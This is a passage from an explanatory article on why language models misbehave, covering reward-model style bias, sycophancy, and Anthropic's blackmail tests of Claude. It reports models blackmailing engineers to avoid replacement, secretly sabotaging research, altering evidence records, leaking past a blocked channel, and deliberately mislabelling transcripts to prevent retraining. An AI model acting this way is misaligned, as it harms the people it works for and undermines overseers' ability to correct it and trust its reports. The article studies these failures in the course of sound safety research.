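where μ sets an extra penalty for rewrites that make the model prefer the rejected answer. The pair's weight in training is 1 − s, but never less than 0.1. If a rewrite reduces the lead from 1.2 to 1.0, the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If removing the headings turns the lead into −0.3, the model was relying on them, and the weight falls to 0.1.

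| Reward model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains are largest where style doesn't help, as they should be if the method reduces reliance on style. But random guessing would score 50% on the Hard pairs, so the smaller model only improved from worse than chance to no better than chance. Its Hard score fell to 38.5% when the researchers calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts that the scores were meant to detect.

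Some rewrites may also have changed the content. For ordinary conversation, the rules allow a rewrite to keep as little as 55% of the original's words, so a smaller lead could reflect lost information. The researchers also didn't use the improved reward models to train a chatbot. DynaCF, like Sarkar's audit, tests only cues that someone has thought to vary, so it would probably have missed the reward for mentioning goblins.

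*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single cue redirects training towards other cues that the reward model still rewards. It also cites experiments in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled errors on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user, which can train a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A common explanation is that people rate agreeable answers more highly and the chatbot learns this preference in training. The fault could then lie in the ratings, the reward model or how strongly training optimises for the reward, and researchers have tried to test these separately.

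*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first examined the ratings. The researchers used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table shows the difference in percentage points for three public collections.

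| Source of the ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Part of the preference for agreement was therefore appropriate, since a good answer agrees with a true claim. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Whether ratings reward flattery seems to depend on the raters and what they are asked to judge. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so the table doesn't show how sycophantic each collection would make a model.

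Researchers retrained copies of a small Llama model with different rewards. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write scoring rules for each. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy to express it and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to express the opposites. That gap of 3 percentage points was up from 0.3 after 10 steps.

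Only the scoring rules differed within each pair, so the comparison is good evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy. The goblin investigation included no comparison of this kind. However, the effect was small even for values picked to produce it, and values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

Adding a short description of the user before the question caused a larger change, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, while a description of someone else made little difference. A developer whose chatbot became more sycophantic after an update might therefore blame the reward when the cause was a new memory feature.

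Shapira and colleagues tested reward models separately from the training that uses them. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses amplified the reward model's existing tendency, increasing sycophancy on questions where the model favoured agreement and reducing it on the others.

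This helps explain an earlier mixed result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But optimising answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, so optimisation didn't push only towards agreement.

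### Which stage of training introduces sycophancy?

Researchers can also locate the fault by testing saved copies of a model from each stage of training. The usual stages, in order, are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Developers of a few open models publish the saved copies, along with much of the training data.

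Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared three open models before and after preference training, using three tests of sycophancy. Before this training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3. The table shows OLMo 3's results on both groups' tests.

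| Test of OLMo 3 | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after rebuttals (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flatters or spares the user's feelings (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Gives up a correct answer after one challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |

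Two of these tests measure similar behaviour, but one used increasingly strong rebuttals, up to citing sources. The other used brief challenges such as "Are you sure?" on questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. The stronger rebuttals may have overturned most of the weakly held answers even before preference training, leaving less room for training to increase the behaviour.

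In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation for such disagreements, which is that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours that arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 copies of models from five families. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected afterwards without giving a reason. Models that had been through the later stages gave way more often. In one family, models gave way most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this.

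Yao and colleagues also explain why counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead. They measure a model's lead, the difference in log probability between its own answer and the suggested one. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 4 doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Later training at least roughly doubled the leads, so the models could look less sycophantic without giving the user's suggestion any less weight.

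Finding the training stage where a behavior appears doesn't identify its original source, because models write much of the data used to train other models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that stronger chatbots wrote many of their fine-tuning examples, and those chatbots had been through preference training. Human ratings could therefore have influenced the examples indirectly, much as the Nerdy reward could have influenced GPT-5.5 through outputs reused as training data.

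Blank and colleagues tested this kind of transfer. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer when challenged. After training on these pairs, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers 35% of the time when challenged. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. The text was identical in both runs, so the choice of which model's answers to reward caused the difference.

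Yet the data contained no obvious source of the sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples showed a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. The preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that most closely matched the change in the model's behaviour did not reduce sycophancy. If a model can acquire a habit from text that never displays it, deleting every example that contains "goblin" may not remove the tendency to mention goblins, even though those examples are easy to find.

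## Claude models that chose blackmail in simulated tests

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model's instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and sharing its values. *Teaching Claude why*, also from Anthropic, reports a rate of up to 96% in other versions of the test.

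The researchers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it preferred to email pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic calls blackmail and similar behaviour agentic misalignment because the model acts as an agent, using tools such as an email account, instead of only answering a user. Researchers call a test that offers a tempting chance to misbehave a honeypot.

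### Three explanations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer, more technical version of Anthropic's account, starts with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as training to write code, might have generalized badly. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text.

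If safety training accidentally rewarded the behavior, the fault would be a proxy objective, like the faulty reward behind ChatGPT's goblins. Bad generalization from other training, such as coding, could be either of two faults. If the coding rewards favored cheating and the model extended the habit to email, those rewards were a proxy objective. If the coding rewards were correct but the model learned to reach its goal by any means, the fault would be goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun.

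Gaps in safety training most closely resemble a coverage gap, but this match is also loose. The pneumonia classifier in World A had learned nothing about children and could only guess, whereas Claude had been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems facing shutdown, much of it science fiction in which the AI turns on people. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. The link between AI characters and treachery holds in fiction but should not hold for Claude, so the explanation combines a coverage gap with something like a spurious correlation.

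Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Anthropic's shorter account lists only two explanations because it treats all faulty rewards in post-training as one explanation. This makes evidence against faulty rewards in safety training look like evidence against faulty rewards anywhere.

### Evidence for a gap in safety training

Anthropic could inspect its own training data, whereas the auditors of commercial face classifiers had to guess what the training data lacked. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats with a user and no tools. That had been enough when models were used mostly for chat. To test how this kind of training affected agentic misalignment, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The misalignment rate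 fell only slightly and levelled off early.

Early versions of Opus 4 readily followed harmful instructions from whoever had set them up, for example by shopping for stolen identities. Anthropic then discovered by accident another gap in the training data. It had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such instructions. It restored the data but also had to make several other changes, and it didn't think the omission was the only cause.

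Kutasov and colleagues also ran an intervention test, though on research sabotage rather than blackmail. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, they replaced the AI's name, Claude, with one picked at random from several others. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, though its rate was still high as Claude. If training had taught the Claude character to misbehave, removing the name should have reduced the behaviour. The result suggests instead that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name. It doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because a habit learned from coding tasks, which may never mention Claude, need not depend on the name.

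In another experiment, the researchers started with a lightly trained version of the model underlying Sonnet 4 and gave it reinforcement learning on conversations in which users made harmful requests. For some of these conversations, they added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model's honeypot scores improved faster than with the plain conversations. This fits the idea that the model had learned safe behavior as something specific to chat. The paper calls the gain "small but significant" in one place and substantial in another. The experiment also doesn't show how much the tools contributed, since the instructions changed at the same time.

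The effect of tools also appears in a model other than Claude. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B 94 dilemmas in which it could keep its goal only by doing harm. In the same scenarios, it chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 73.8% of the time when it had to pick one of five tools.

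This shows that the form of the response matters, but it doesn't show that Qwen's safety training lacked examples with tools. Qwen was also more likely to refuse when the same dilemmas were placed in a fictional scenario than when they were stated in a few lines, which is some evidence against the idea that models misbehave because a test reads like fiction.

### Falling back on pretraining text

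Direct evidence shows that pretraining text can resurface in Claude's behaviour. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in an earlier Anthropic experiment, and mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from that experiment. The model's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment. Anthropic largely removed the effect with a small targeted dataset. It concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have influenced the model's behaviour more broadly, so they don't explain the blackmail.

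Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what a base model had absorbed in pretraining by training it on synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. They began with 14 million tokens (short chunks of text) of stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The misalignment rate fell even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. A larger collection that combined stories with blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

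The starting rate of blackmail may be better evidence than the improvement. In one set of these experiments, a model trained to chat only on a generic set of conversations chose blackmail more than 60% of the time. It had no reinforcement learning of its own, so rewards given to it can't be the cause. Rewards could still have affected it indirectly, because the conversations came from Anthropic's regular reinforcement learning, and OLMo 3 picked up a habit from another model's outputs even though those outputs never displayed it.

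In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining text in a more controlled way. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents about AI covered the situations in only one of them.

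| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time in covered situations, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

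Pretraining text about AI therefore influences behaviour, but the table only modestly supports the idea that ordinary text makes models misbehave. The model trained on ordinary text chose good behaviour slightly more often than the 50% expected from picking options at random. Adding documents about misaligned AI made no difference in situations those documents didn't cover. The models were too small to act as agents, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each kind of text.

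### Ten thousand good examples with little effect

If the model misbehaved because its safety training lacked such situations, adding them should have greatly reduced the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues tried this first. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots, collected the model's own responses and kept about 10,000 in which it didn't misbehave. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15% across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

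The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The model now discussed its ethical obligations instead of just declining to misbehave. Training on the responses generated with the best instruction reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 3%.

| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
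|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Larger set of honeypots with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

Only the responses changed between 15% and 3%. The same situations helped a little or a lot depending on the responses paired with them, so the difference doesn't look like a coverage gap. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because cutting several of the datasets to 8,000 conversations each gave similar results.

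One possible explanation is that many rules fit examples that show only the right action. A model that declines to sabotage a rival AI in 10,000 stories may have learned not to sabotage rivals, or to refrain only when an email warns against it. Responses that explain why sabotage is wrong narrow down the possible rules. If this is right, the training lacked a reason for the behaviour rather than a kind of situation.

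The advice data support this reading. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude explained what it would recommend. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude has no tools in this data and faces no dilemma of its own, yet training on 3 million tokens of it worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. If the main problem had been a lack of tool use in training, chats without tools should not have fixed it. The model could probably already reason about such dilemmas but had not applied that reasoning to its own actions, much as BERT had learned grammar it didn't use.

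Supporters of the gap explanation could reply that the missing cases were ethical dilemmas in general, with or without tools. That may be true, but it would make the explanation hard to test, because any data that helped would count as filling the gap.

The reasons included in the responses may not be what reduced misbehavior either. The first 10,000 responses came from the model itself, which already behaved well in about four out of five test runs, so much of that data repeated what it would have done anyway. The responses written under extra instructions differed more from its usual behavior and gave it more to learn. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate of misbehavior fell further when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training.

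In the final rewrite of the advice data, Claude revised each response to fit the constitution. This could likewise have changed the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasoning. Researchers could test whether the explanations matter by deleting only them from the rewritten responses and training on the rest.

Training on near-copies of the test also hardly improved Claude's scores on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, a drawback similar to the one seen in the held-out tests on BERT. The model trained on the advice data, by contrast, had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared.

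### Do the experiments rule out the other explanations?

Kutasov and colleagues reject the other two explanations mainly because of their reinforcement learning runs. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then applied reinforcement learning to each in some of Anthropic's harmlessness environments. All four became better aligned, including the one that wasn't trained on the documents, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead.

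This is reasonable evidence that safety training did not accidentally reward the behavior, since such a reward should have made the rate rise. It is not conclusive, because the runs used only a subset of the environments, and Anthropic had revised its environments and rewards since Claude 4.

The runs can't rule out the other training as a cause, because they didn't include it. To detect bad generalization from coding or other capabilities training, researchers would have to measure a model's blackmail rate before and after that training. Kutasov and colleagues say their usual process includes a similar comparison, between training with and without a suspect environment, but they report none for this case.

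That explanation also has some experimental support. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which models learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks and then misbehaved more broadly, including by sabotaging safety research. Standard safety training left up to 70% of the misalignment in place. The experiment shows that coding rewards can have such effects, but it doesn't establish that they did in Claude 4.

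Anthropic reported that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier Claude models, which had presumably also received safety training mainly on chats and been trained on similar science fiction. If so, these shared factors can't explain the increase by themselves. Opus 4 was also more inclined to take initiative when working with tools, which could have come from its capabilities training. Or it may have been better than earlier models at spotting the opportunity for blackmail.

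### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what Anthropic reported. The predictions are simplified, since several causes could have acted together.

| Experiment | Safety training rewarded blackmail | Other training generalized badly | Safety training had gaps | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before reinforcement learning | Low rate | Low rate | High rate | Over 60% |
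| Safety training alone | Rate rises | No rise | Rate falls slowly or levels off | Slight fall, then level |
| Capabilities training alone | Little change | Rate rises | Little change | None reported |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AI | Rate may fall | Rate may fall | Rate falls | Fell from 65% to 19% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive but the least useful for telling the explanations apart. If coding rewards had taught a model to pursue its goals ruthlessly, training it on thousands of stories about a scrupulous AI could still improve its behavior, even though a lack of such stories had not caused the problem. The mixed sample of new patients in the pneumonia example was ambiguous in the same way.

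Among the four models trained from scratch, adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered misaligned choices by 36 points, while removing most discussion of AI lowered them by only 14. A successful repair can therefore mislead researchers about the cause of an error. It would be a mistake to blame all 36 points on bad stories about AI, because removing those stories along with most other discussion of AI produced less than half that improvement.

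The distinction matters more for preventing future failures than for fixing the models' behavior in this test. If gaps in safety training were the cause, Anthropic should broaden that training as it gives models new abilities. If coding rewards contributed, every new set of coding tasks could bring the problem back, and the added stories would only hide it for a while. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and that they wouldn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

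The researchers state other limits. They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, not on the larger Opus models, and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also can't explain some results, such as why training on documents teaches models the constitution better than training on chats does. Other companies' models may respond differently.

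### What a blackmail rate of zero means

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored zero for blackmail on this test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the score is weak evidence of better behaviour in general, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios very similar to the test. In less similar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Newer models may have a different advantage, because Anthropic had published the blackmail scenario by the time it trained them and their pretraining data could have included descriptions of it.

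A model can also have a low rate of harmful action without refusing to cause harm. When Qwen had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox on its own, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but 84% of runs ended with neither harm nor refusal. This doesn't seem to explain Claude's low rate. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on the advice data considers blackmail, rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepts the shutdown.

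A more serious problem is that Claude often recognises the test. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5 (the report released with the model), which omits the full results of these tests because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal patterns linked to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training.

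Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examined patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular words. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while the model read the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. When researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

This intervention is good evidence that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though switching off patterns may also disturb other processing. To that extent the model had a shortcut, because signs of a staged scenario went with good behaviour in the tests but might be missing when a real company gives Claude access to its email. The 7% rate is far below those of the Claude 4 models, so recognising the test can't account for most of the improvement unless the researchers missed many of the relevant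 patterns.

### New scenarios in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in Claude models and models from five other developers. They searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour in particular models, so the rates they found can't be used to rank the developers fairly. They ran the main scenarios only 20 times per model, and a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16% of the time.

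In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment on another AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but several blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.7 did this least often, in 2 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 most often, in 13 of 20. In another scenario, a company founder asks an assistant to hide a suspicious payment from investors. Opus 4.6 altered records that could serve as evidence in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 1, and DeepSeek V4 in every run.

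In a third scenario, Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on the blackmail test, raised concerns about a misleading safety claim at a fictional version of Anthropic. Managers dismissed the concerns, and the system blocked the model's email to outside auditors. Opus 4.5 then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question about the claim. She posted the question in a channel shared with researchers at other organisations.

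In a controlled comparison, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In each of the 18 transcripts, the AI had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Opus 4.8 that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. The error rate was 3.3% when they told it that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this purpose instead.

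Only the stated use of the label had changed, so that use must have influenced the answers. The model's written reasoning supports this, as it included objections to discouraging an AI from refusing harmful requests. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the errors, and Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

Claude had ethical reasons and acted on them by returning a false label when it could have declined to give one, so these errors don't fit the idea that its training lacked such reasons. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether training on ethical reasoning contributed to the errors. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with the advice data used to remedy blackmail and another without it, then comparing how often each returns false labels on the same labelling task.
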